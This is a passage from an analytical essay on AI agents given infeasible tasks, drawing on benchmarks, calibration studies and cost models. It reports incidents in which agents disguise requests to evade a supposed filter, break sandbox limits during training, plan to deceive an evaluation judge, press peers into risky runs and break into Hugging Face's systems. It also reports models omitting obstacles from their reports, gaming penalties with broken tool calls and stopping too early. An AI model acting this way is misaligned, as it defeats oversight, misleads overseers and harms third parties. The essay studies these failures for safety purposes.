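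Some false continues were harmless. In 91 of the 100 that the researchers read, the agent gave an answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models remembered answers from the public benchmarks. They describe the false continues as correctly completed tasks, but their count of such tasks includes every false continue, so it is unclear how many answers were right. Agents that offered suggestions instead of the word "STOP" could also count as continuing, which affected the comparison of models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered the false-continue rate of two mid-sized Qwen models by 14.6 percentage points each, but raised the largest model's rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, partly because that model tended to list outside services the user could try.

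### Planning before acting

Splitting the work between two models made a much larger difference. In a planner-executor design, one model breaks the task into steps and identifies the tools for each, and another carries out the plan.

| Model | False-continue rate alone | Rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
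| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The ranges come from pairing a planner with different executors, which changed the rate by less than five points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes the missing tool before work begins. That is plausible, and such planning resembles the first step of a task audit.

But the two models that did worst alone became the best planners, which is a reason to doubt that result. A planner that refused every task would have a false-continue rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so their results don't show how many feasible tasks the planners would have refused. The combined score for each pair doesn't show this either, because for feasible tasks it uses the success rate of the executor working alone.

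For single agents, the study reports average completion rates between 50% and 60% on the original, solvable tasks. False stops and failed attempts would both count as failures in those rates, so the study doesn't give a false-stop rate for any of its agents. I would not choose a planner-executor design based on its figures without running the same pair on solvable tasks.

### Recognising a block without acting on it

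Chen and colleagues made tasks from Terminal-Bench and the retail part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, impossible to complete, then tested agents on both the altered tasks and the solvable originals. In one altered task, the agent was told to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. To pass an altered task, the agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason.

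Before any tuning, an agent built on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%) but met all the conditions for a correct response in only 26 (40.6%). Some of the 28 failures in which it identified the obstacle may be procedural, because an agent that explained the obstacle without formally abandoning the task would also fail. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it was 22 percentage points in another evaluation before tuning, compared with 44 in this one.

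Agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only during the work. Even after tuning, they stopped properly on 44% of such tasks in Terminal-Bench and 24% in the retail set, compared with at least 65% when the obstacle was visible from the start. On 11 new retail tasks of this kind, they never stopped properly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with tasks it should decline, notes that many actions are irreversible, so an agent that recognizes an obstacle only after taking such an action can't undo it by admitting the mistake.

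Agents can also complete part of a task without reporting the obstacle that blocked the rest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. The models' system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles", so making the models better at recognizing obstacles would not have been enough to fix the reports. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

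### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest way to learn what an agent believes is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Early results with single questions were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models could also learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

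A forecaster is well calibrated if the tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. Suppose two agents each face ten tasks and will solve four of them. Agent A predicts 40% for every task. Agent B predicts 90% for the four it will solve and 70% for the six it won't.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 40% | 78% |
| Actual success | 40% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.46 |
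| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. For B it is 0.4 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.6 × |0.7 − 0| = 0.46. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help decide which tasks to withhold. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet anyone who knew how its past predictions compared with results could withhold every task it rated below 80% and be right each time. Calibration matters more when the agent itself uses the prediction, for instance to decide whether to continue.

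Neither measure separates an infeasible task from one that is too hard for this agent. A prediction of 20% could mean either.

### How well agents predict their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that the model could solve about half.

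With a chance of success p, a contract is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 0.5. If it estimates p at 0.7 but the true value is 0.3, it expects to gain 40 cents on average but loses 40 cents instead. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

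This gives some support to the evasion model's assumption that agents act on their own estimates. However, the models tested had no chance to break a rule under the contracts, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and had another copy of each model estimate the chance of success at several points. The estimates had larger errors on longer tasks.

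| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, which may explain some of this apparent overconfidence. But even if a correct fix had been wrongly marked as a failure on every broken task, counting those fixes would add only about 30 points to the success rates, and the agents' estimates after the work were 34 to 55 points too high.

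Seeing the finished work didn't help the models judge it. In all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterward, although the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one task where a one-line fix failed, a reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

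Instructions to look for faults reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's error fell only because its estimates were generally lower, and a statistical correction lowered them more accurately. Asking several models for a second opinion would have helped little, because in 87% of cases all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

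### Losing confidence partway through

Claude's estimates fell during 97% of its runs and GPT's during 71%, but a falling estimate was not a useful warning of failure. For both models, the average estimates for runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed stayed within about five points of each other. Ending runs whenever confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failed runs at almost the same rate.

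This also matters for evasion, because an agent that compares its permitted route with a forbidden one halfway through a job may be just as discouraged when it is about to succeed as when it is about to fail. This prediction comes from the model of evasion. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test it, since they didn't offer their agents a forbidden route.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They questioned the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy assess it. The models and tasks also differed. An agent may give its own unfinished work a higher chance of success than an observer would, but testing that would require asking both about the same runs.

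Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state its confidence at every step and rewarded each statement with

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honest estimates earn the most. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43. In simulated household tasks, this kind of training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

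The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could often tell from the first step. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting which tasks will fail is more useful for a feasibility check, because the warning comes before the agent has done anything. However, people still have to find out whether the task is infeasible or just too hard for a small model.

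### Stopping too soon

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, models were overconfident far more often than they were underconfident. They gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the attempts that failed, and under 30% to only 11% of those that succeeded. But at the three-quarter point, Claude estimated 17% when its true success rate was 27%.

Tuning an agent to stop at blocked tasks can also make it stop wrongly at feasible ones. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to rewrite the prompts and control program around their agent, without changing the model. When the search rewarded only correct stops, the agent's score on the blocked Terminal-Bench tasks used for tuning rose from 45% to 94%. On feasible tasks outside the tuning set, it wrongly stopped in 4.4% of runs. An agent also tuned to solve feasible tasks wrongly stopped in 0.7% of runs, but its score on blocked tasks reached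 only 77%.

In the retail set, after tuning on blocked tasks alone, the agent handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly, the same as before, but the number of new feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 of 32 to 9. These losses aren't all false stops, because an agent can also fail a feasible task without stopping. After tuning on both kinds, it still solved 19 feasible tasks and handled 10 blocked tasks correctly. These were single runs, but they suggest that a team should also use feasible tasks to test any new instruction about stopping.

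Asking an agent to reconsider takes fewer resources. In the retail set, one neutral request led the agent to correct 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and change only 2.5% of its right ones. In Terminal-Bench, the request corrected none of the runs in which the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task, and about 13% of the runs in which it had abandoned one no longer met the full standard afterwards. The request also made the agent wrongly stop in 2.3% of feasible Terminal-Bench runs and 3.5% of feasible retail runs.

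An agent can misjudge its budget as well as its task. Suppose a model can handle 200,000 tokens in one session, has used 110,000 and needs another 40,000 to finish. It has 90,000 left, so the task is feasible. If it wrongly estimates that it has used 180,000, it may stop unnecessarily with the work half done. It may also violate a safety constraint by skipping the remaining backups to fit the job into the 20,000 tokens it estimates are left.

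Showing the agent the true figure, as Lamb and colleagues did at every turn, removes that error. The agent still has to estimate how many tokens the remaining work will take, which is hard because token use varies so much between runs.

### Filters that did not exist

Sometimes an agent acts as though a restriction exists and tries to get round it. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) describes about 16,500 scans made between April and June 2026 of a statistics site run by the UN's trade and development body. The agents appear to have been looking for public economic data. Rowan H-J considers it highly likely that they were OpenAI's, because they used labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and shared internet addresses with earlier activity that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, according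 to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*.

Some of the obstacles were real. The agents could apparently only read web pages, but the site released the data only after a form was submitted. They got round this by having a public scanning service open a page that submitted the form. The agents' exact tasks and instructions are not public, so it is unclear whether they had a permitted way to get the data.

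In mid-May, the agents also began splitting the site's access key and words such as "POST" into pieces, apparently to hide them from a filter. Rowan H-J found that there was no such filter. The key wasn't secret either, since the site's own data viewer sends it.

The agents may have disguised their requests without being convinced that a filter existed. Suppose success is worth 1, using a disguise reduces that value by 0.01, and the disguise always defeats a filter that would otherwise block the request. Disguising the request is then worthwhile whenever the agent thinks the chance of a filter is above 1%. An agent that treats a possible rule as something to get around needs only a slight suspicion that the rule exists to start hiding what it does.

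Clearer error messages would help with the mistaken belief. If a request fails with only an error code, the agent has to guess whether a rule, a fault or its own mistake caused the failure. If the message includes the cause and the permitted alternative, the agent doesn't have to guess, although an agent willing to evade rules could use that information too.

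## Incidents in which agents were given blocked tasks

Researchers blocked the tasks on purpose in most of the experiments above, but in 2026 OpenAI accidentally gave its own models blocked tasks several times during training and testing. Some of the agents went outside their limits, and in July a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

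### Missing files and a timestamp

On May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, nobody had meant to set an impossible task. During a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get past its restrictions.

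Four days later, in another training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on a shared system asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file. It had some internet access and searched public sources. When it found nothing, it went outside its limits to keep looking. Other agents found notes like the first one and added their own, and over the following weeks the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

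In a third training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, went outside its limits and changed the time. The training system rewarded it for finishing.

A reward like this can do more damage on an infeasible task than on a feasible one. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. On a feasible task, seven attempts succeed within the rules and one succeeds by breaking a rule, so all eight score 1. None is above average, so training doesn't reinforce the violation. On an infeasible task, the seven attempts that stay within the rules score 0 and the one that breaks a rule scores 1. The average is 0.125, so training pushes the agent towards the violation by 0.875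 and away from each of the other attempts by 0.125.

OpenAI's training may weigh attempts differently, but the company found that in one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on. They did this especially often when tools or internet access were missing or not working.

Another agent earned a reward for a violation even though its task may well have been feasible. It had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs, but it obtained the hidden copy and submitted that instead.

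### The July break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which contains 898 real security flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent receives an input that triggers it and must turn this into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a secret value, called a flag, from the target. The agent must use the flaw it was given, even if the same program has others that are easier to exploit.

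Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the instructions made the rule about the specified flaw clear. The agents discussed the rule at length and worked hard to get around it.

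OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on July 7, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

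OpenAI reviewed many attempts by different models and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

Part of that ratio may be due to how long the agents ran, rather than to the tasks being impossible. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to find the board. Suppose every agent has a 2% chance per hour of finding it. An agent that finishes in two hours has a 4% chance of finding the board, and one that works for three days has a 77% chance, so running time alone makes the second agent 19 times as likely to join. OpenAI's agents did often run for days, and the company found that participation rose with reasoning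 effort, a setting that controls how long a model may think.

### How many of the tasks were impossible

Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if the target software can't be exploited using the specified flaw. This matches how earlier sections use "infeasible". Another flaw might still give the agent the flag, but using it would break the rule.

The benchmark's creators reportedly estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. The estimate seems to come from an email exchange described in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, in which they put the solvable share at 60% to 70%. That share applies when the target's normal security defences are off. If OpenAI had switched them on, more of the tasks would have been impossible.

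The same post gives the benchmark's size as 869 tasks instead of 898, probably because the first public release contained 869 of the 898. The estimate amounts to 261 to 348 impossible tasks out of 869, or 269 to 359 out of 898.

All of these numbers are well above 198. If at least 261 tasks are impossible, OpenAI's models must have passed at least 63 of them. Agents could have done so if they obtained the flag by a forbidden route. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags but used the specified flaw for only 120 of them. Wang and colleagues used AI judges to check whether agents had used the specified flaw, but OpenAI's version of the test apparently had no such judge. The 198 may therefore leave out impossible tasks that agents passed by breaking the rule, and it may include feasible tasks that are too hard for current models. The creators' estimate could also be too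 pessimistic, since it isn't a count of tasks proved impossible.

In one case, an agent had a specific argument that exploiting a flaw in its target program could not give it the flag. The program discarded the output that the flaw affected, and no other part of the code used that output. If the agent read the code correctly, its argument is close to an infeasibility certificate. The agent then posted the first message on the main July board, asking others for ideas.

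Agents can also be too quick to call a task impossible. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the specified flaw unusable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved seven. The older Opus 4.6 spent an average of 67 minutes and solved 15, including at least eight that Opus 4.7 did not, so some of Opus 4.7's early stops may have been mistaken. In a few other runs, an agent judged the specified flaw unusable and broke the rule by looking for a different one.

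### A judge that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judges, and concluded that a judge would read the record of each run and reject any improperly obtained flag.

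The agents put much of their effort into ways of deceiving this judge, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the grading system and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The researchers did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI's own account places more emphasis on the search for solutions.

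The model of evasion helps explain why the threat of a judge didn't make the agents stop. Suppose an agent with an infeasible task gets 0 for stopping and 1 for a flag the judge accepts. Submitting the flag directly takes 0.02 in effort, and the agent expects a 1% chance that the judge will accept it, so this option is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. A long project to deceive the judge takes 0.2 in effort and has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The agent therefore chooses the long project over stopping or submitting the flag directly. These numbers are invented, but many of the real agents had budgets large enough for several days of work, so they could take on long projects.

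Some agents also falsely believed that merely seeing the flag had disqualified them, because the judge would find it in their records. This made them willing to risk their own runs. Other agents pressed them to join dangerous experiments for the group's benefit, arguing that these agents had nothing left to lose. Several agreed, and some of their runs crashed as a result.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One of them noted that there was no user to notify. Giving GPT-5 a working way to exit the task greatly reduced its cheating in ImpossibleBench, so an exit might have helped here, although the research model was unusually persistent and could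 have responded differently.

### How much the blocked tasks explain

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. The sequence of events supports this. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and their search led them to the board. Once there, they responded strongly to each other. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined in, and many did work that could not help with their own tasks. An impossible task may explain why an agent was on the board, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agent then attacked another company.

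OpenAI later measured how often agents taking ExploitGym broke into systems outside their task. In preliminary runs, Codex's instructions and control program could reduce this to less than 1% of the rate under plain research instructions. If the tasks were the same in both cases, impossible tasks alone don't cause the break-ins. OpenAI hasn't reported an experiment that keeps the research instructions but removes the 198 never-solved tasks. That would come much closer to measuring what the blocked tasks contributed.

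It is also unknown how most agents with impossible tasks behaved. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had a never-solved task. Only 1,200 agents joined the board, so at least 73% of those 4,400 would have stayed off it. They may have stopped safely, run out of budget or cheated in some other way.

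The independent investigation can't fill this gap, because its records came almost entirely from agents that had been on the board. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

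The training cases have a similar problem. OpenAI found several of them by searching old records for the kind of behaviour it had seen in July, so they show that such behaviour occurred but not how often. An agent that reports a missing file and stops doesn't cause an incident, so nobody looks for it. These agents were also in training or evaluation, without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often deployed agents would do the same, though a better guide to what a capable agent may do with few safeguards.

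### Which cases a check would have caught

For three of the four tasks in the table, an ordinary task audit would probably have found the obstacle before the agent started.

| Task | What was missing | How a check could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Access to the linked files | Open each link from the agent's environment |
| Protein database | The file itself | Confirm that every required file is available |
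| Timestamp | A way to set the time | Try to complete the task using only the interface |
| ExploitGym | For many tasks, a known attack using the specified flaw | Run known attacks, and mark the remaining tasks "unknown" |

ExploitGym is much harder to check because nobody has a reference solution for every task. Some of the Linux tasks come from a collection of flaws that people have already exploited, and those attacks can serve as witness plans if they still work in the benchmark's set-up. For most of the other tasks, an auditor would have to find an attack, which is what the benchmark tests, or prove that none exists.

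Agents' failure to solve a task does not prove that it is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. OpenAI's models have since produced correct answers for 700 of the tasks. These must include at least 461 (700 − 239) of the 659 unsolved tasks, or 70%, although the models may have reached some of those answers by forbidden methods. An auditor who had removed all 659 would have discarded many of the tasks that best show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

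Even from a result of "unknown", OpenAI would have learned that it was about to give persistent agents, with several days to work, hundreds of tasks that might have no permitted solution. The company also had an earlier warning. In late June its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. After a related outage in early July, they fixed the security weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 8, agents with tasks that had never been solved were again looking for a way out.

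The missing files in May would have been far easier to catch, at least individually. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable systems and small configuration errors make this difficult at the scale of its training runs. A program could open every link and look for every file, then repeat the test during the run in case something stopped working. These checks might have prevented the May message board as well as some wasted attempts, because the board's first message was the request for the protein file. Agents might have created such a board anyway, since OpenAI found that others had begun leaving notes in shared systems just to store information for themselves.

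## Using a feasibility check to decide on deployment

A feasibility check can find that a task is feasible, infeasible or undetermined, and somebody then has to decide what happens to the task. If it is feasible, the agent can start, preferably with the witness plan. If it is infeasible, there are usually several ways to deal with it. The database migration with 6-minute approvals takes 492 minutes and has a deadline of 480, which leaves these options:

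| Decision | What it means for the migration |
|---|---|
| Change the task | Migrate 11 tables, which takes 451 minutes |
| Extend the deadline | Allow 12 more minutes |
| Grant a specific permission | Let the agent back up the next table while it waits for an approval, which cuts the total to 420 minutes |
| Hand work to a person | Have an engineer migrate the twelfth table the next day |
| Cancel | Leave all the tables on the old server |

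The best choice depends on facts that aren't in the timetable. If customers start using the database at the deadline, even 12 extra minutes may cause serious problems, whereas letting the agent work while it waits has almost no downside.

A new permission should cover the missing step and as little else as possible. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so the company gave them shared credentials for the internal service that supplied the packages. The credentials also allowed the agents to write files to the service, and according to OpenAI, the agents used this access to build their first message board without exploiting any security flaw.

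A task may still be worth attempting when the check can't determine whether it is feasible. An engineer can try the doubtful part first, or the agent can start with read-only access, a small budget and a proper way to report that it is blocked. The small budget matters because the longer OpenAI let its agents work on the July hacking test, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment.

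### Who may loosen a safety constraint

The migration would also meet its deadline if the agent skipped two of the twelve approvals. This saves 12 minutes, the same amount the extension adds, so a program searching for the smallest repair could rate the two as equally good. The timetable includes how long an approval takes but not what it prevents. Someone who knows why the rule exists has to weigh that, because the people it protects may not be the people who need the migration finished on time.

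If a system waived approvals whenever a task would otherwise be late, the approval requirement would apply only to tasks with time to spare. An agent would also have a reason to report that it was blocked, because each report could get a rule waived. A person should therefore decide whether to waive a rule for a particular task, and record the decision. The Army officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed had been making such decisions privately, while their superiors received reports of full compliance.

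Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft meant to govern the company's own models, proposes an order of priority for such rules. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, absolute constraints on matters such as weapons capable of mass harm come first. The policies of the operator, such as a business using the model, come next, followed by the user's preferences. A sensible reading is that users can waive their own preferences but not the operator's policies, and that neither users nor operators can waive the absolute constraints.

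Software can help people make these decisions. Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. When the reviewer asks for confirmation, a good decision still depends on the user's attention, which may fade after many requests.

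### How strict the check should be

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks for its agents, and 100 of them are infeasible. Its feasibility check correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the 900 feasible tasks.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Infeasible | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 875 tasks that pass the check (2.3%) are infeasible, down from 10% beforehand. But 45 of the 125 flagged tasks (36%) are feasible. Cancelling every flagged task would lose the company a lot of useful work, so it should look at them more closely first.

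These percentages depend on how common infeasible tasks are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were infeasible, the same check would flag 8 of them along with about 50 feasible ones, and 86% of its flags would be wrong.

The company can make the check stricter, for example by requiring more slack before a task passes. The check then misses fewer infeasible tasks but flags more feasible ones. Suppose each wrong flag takes an hour of somebody's time, which costs $50. The table shows the total cost of both kinds of error at three settings, for different average amounts of harm the agent does when given an infeasible task.

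| Setting | Infeasible tasks missed | Feasible tasks flagged | Total if a miss costs $50 | If it costs $250 | If it costs $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 9 | **$2,450** | $10,450 | $100,450 |
| Middle | 20 | 45 | $3,250 | **$7,250** | $52,250 |
| Strict | 5 | 180 | $9,250 | $10,250 | **$21,500** |

When the check misses an infeasible task, an agent that can only read files might waste $50 of computing. An agent that can send payments might break a rule on one in ten of these tasks and do $25,000 of damage each time, so each miss costs $2,500 on average. The middle setting is cheaper than the lenient one when a miss costs more than $90, and the strict setting is the cheapest when a miss costs more than $450.

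Averages are a poor guide if the worst case is ruinous or the harm falls on other people. The July agents broke into another company's systems, and a developer that counted only its own losses from such a break-in would choose a check that is too lenient. The calculation also treats each missed task as independent, but those agents recruited one another.

### Repairing tasks or training agents to stop

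A company can also reduce the harm from each miss by training its agents to stop safely. Opinions differ somewhat on whether this training or repairing the tasks deserves more effort.

One argument for repairing tasks first is that training on a broken task can reward an agent for breaking a rule, as OpenAI's timestamp task did, and the agent may then break rules in other tasks. Repairing a task also helps every agent that attempts it, including agents with no special training.

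The main counterargument is that nobody can check every task at scale, a difficulty OpenAI reports with its training runs. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about two hours to judge each task they reviewed. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 tasks would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. Automated auditors need less human labor, but those Buchanan and colleagues used caught only 71% of the faulty tasks. If 10,000 of the 100,000 tasks were faulty, about 2,900 would get through, and other tasks would break after the audit.

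In August 2026, after investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out its plan for training agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The company is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

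Training agents to stop also depends on feasibility checks, because a grader can reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task only if that task is labelled as broken. If OpenAI used the check in the example to label its training tasks, 36% of the tasks labelled infeasible would be feasible, and the grader would reward agents for wrongly stopping on them. An agent that stopped safely on any of the 20 infeasible tasks that the check missed would get no credit. Labels are more reliable for tasks that researchers have broken on purpose, such as those Cheng and colleagues made by removing tools (about 95% were right in the sample that people checked).

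The two approaches also work better together. Suppose that, after training, the agent that can send payments commits violations on one infeasible task in a hundred instead of one in ten. A miss then costs $250 on average instead of $2,500. Without a check or training, the 100 infeasible tasks cost $250,000. Training alone reduces this to $25,000, and the strict check alone reduces it to $21,500. With both, the company can switch to the middle setting and pay $7,250.

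I would start with checks that a program can run on every task, such as looking for missing files, because they require few resources. Training the model to stop is then most valuable for tasks like those in ExploitGym, where it's often impossible to determine feasibility with a check.

### Making a safe stop worth more than a violation

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model that can't complete a task without breaking the code must fail the task and not look for a way around the rules, according to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that a model must count any violation of the code as a failure.

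In the earlier model of evasion, success was worth 1, and evasion worked 95% of the time at a cost of 0.1. If a violation counts as a failure, evasion is worth −0.1 and an agent does better by stopping, even if stopping is worth nothing. In training, however, this works only if the grader detects the violation. If it catches a share d of successful evasions and gives the rest full marks, evasion is worth

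0.95(1 − d) − 0.1

Evasion earns a score above zero on average unless the grader catches more than 89% of violations. OpenAI's plan also rewards stopping safely. If a safe stop earns 0.5, the grader has to catch only about 37% of violations to make evasion the worse option. A developer whose graders often miss violations therefore has a strong reason to give credit for stopping.

There is no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's rule works. The company hadn't used the draft to train any models when it published it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that training would follow six weeks of public feedback, and the company planned to release a revised version later in 2026.

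### Whether rewarding stops produces false stops

An agent that earns credit for stopping may give up on tasks it could have finished, especially hard ones. Suppose a correct stop earns 1, a false stop earns 0, and the agent considers only permitted routes. It puts the chance that the task is infeasible at q, and expects to finish with probability r if the task is feasible. Stopping is then worth q and continuing is worth (1 − q)r, so the agent stops when

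q > r / (1 + r)

On an easy task, with r at 0.9, the agent stops if it estimates the chance of infeasibility at above 47%. On a hard task, with r at 0.2, it stops at anything above 17%, so it gives up on many tasks it judges probably feasible. Subtracting 1 for every false stop raises the two thresholds to 66% and 55%. But this penalty makes an unsure agent keep going longer, which gives it more time to find a forbidden route.

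Cursor's coding model Composer may have learned something similar. According to AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a second-hand account, the model began to make deliberately broken tool calls on hard tasks. Cursor had been filtering malformed outputs out of the training data, so a broken call probably let the model avoid the penalty for a failed attempt. This suggests that a model can learn to use an exit mainly on hard tasks if exiting is penalized less than failing. However, this wasn't a safe stop, because the model reported nothing.

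Most of the measured results come from changing prompts and tools without further training the model. After Chen and colleagues tuned an agent, it wrongly stopped in 4.4% of feasible Terminal-Bench runs, or 0.7% when the tuning also rewarded finished work. Gomez and Matter found that a policy and a reporting tool didn't reduce the number of solvable tasks that agents completed.

A false-stop rate of 4.4% would be affordable in the payments example. It would stop about 38 of the 855 feasible tasks that pass the middle check, adding roughly $1,900 to the $7,250 cost. The rate could be quite different for a model trained by reinforcement learning to stop, and OpenAI's announcement of its plan doesn't include a false-stop rate.

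The plan also has to produce agents that report what blocked them. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol left obstacles out of their reports, but this is only weak evidence that the plan isn't working, because it is unclear how much of the new training those models had received.

### When an answer expires

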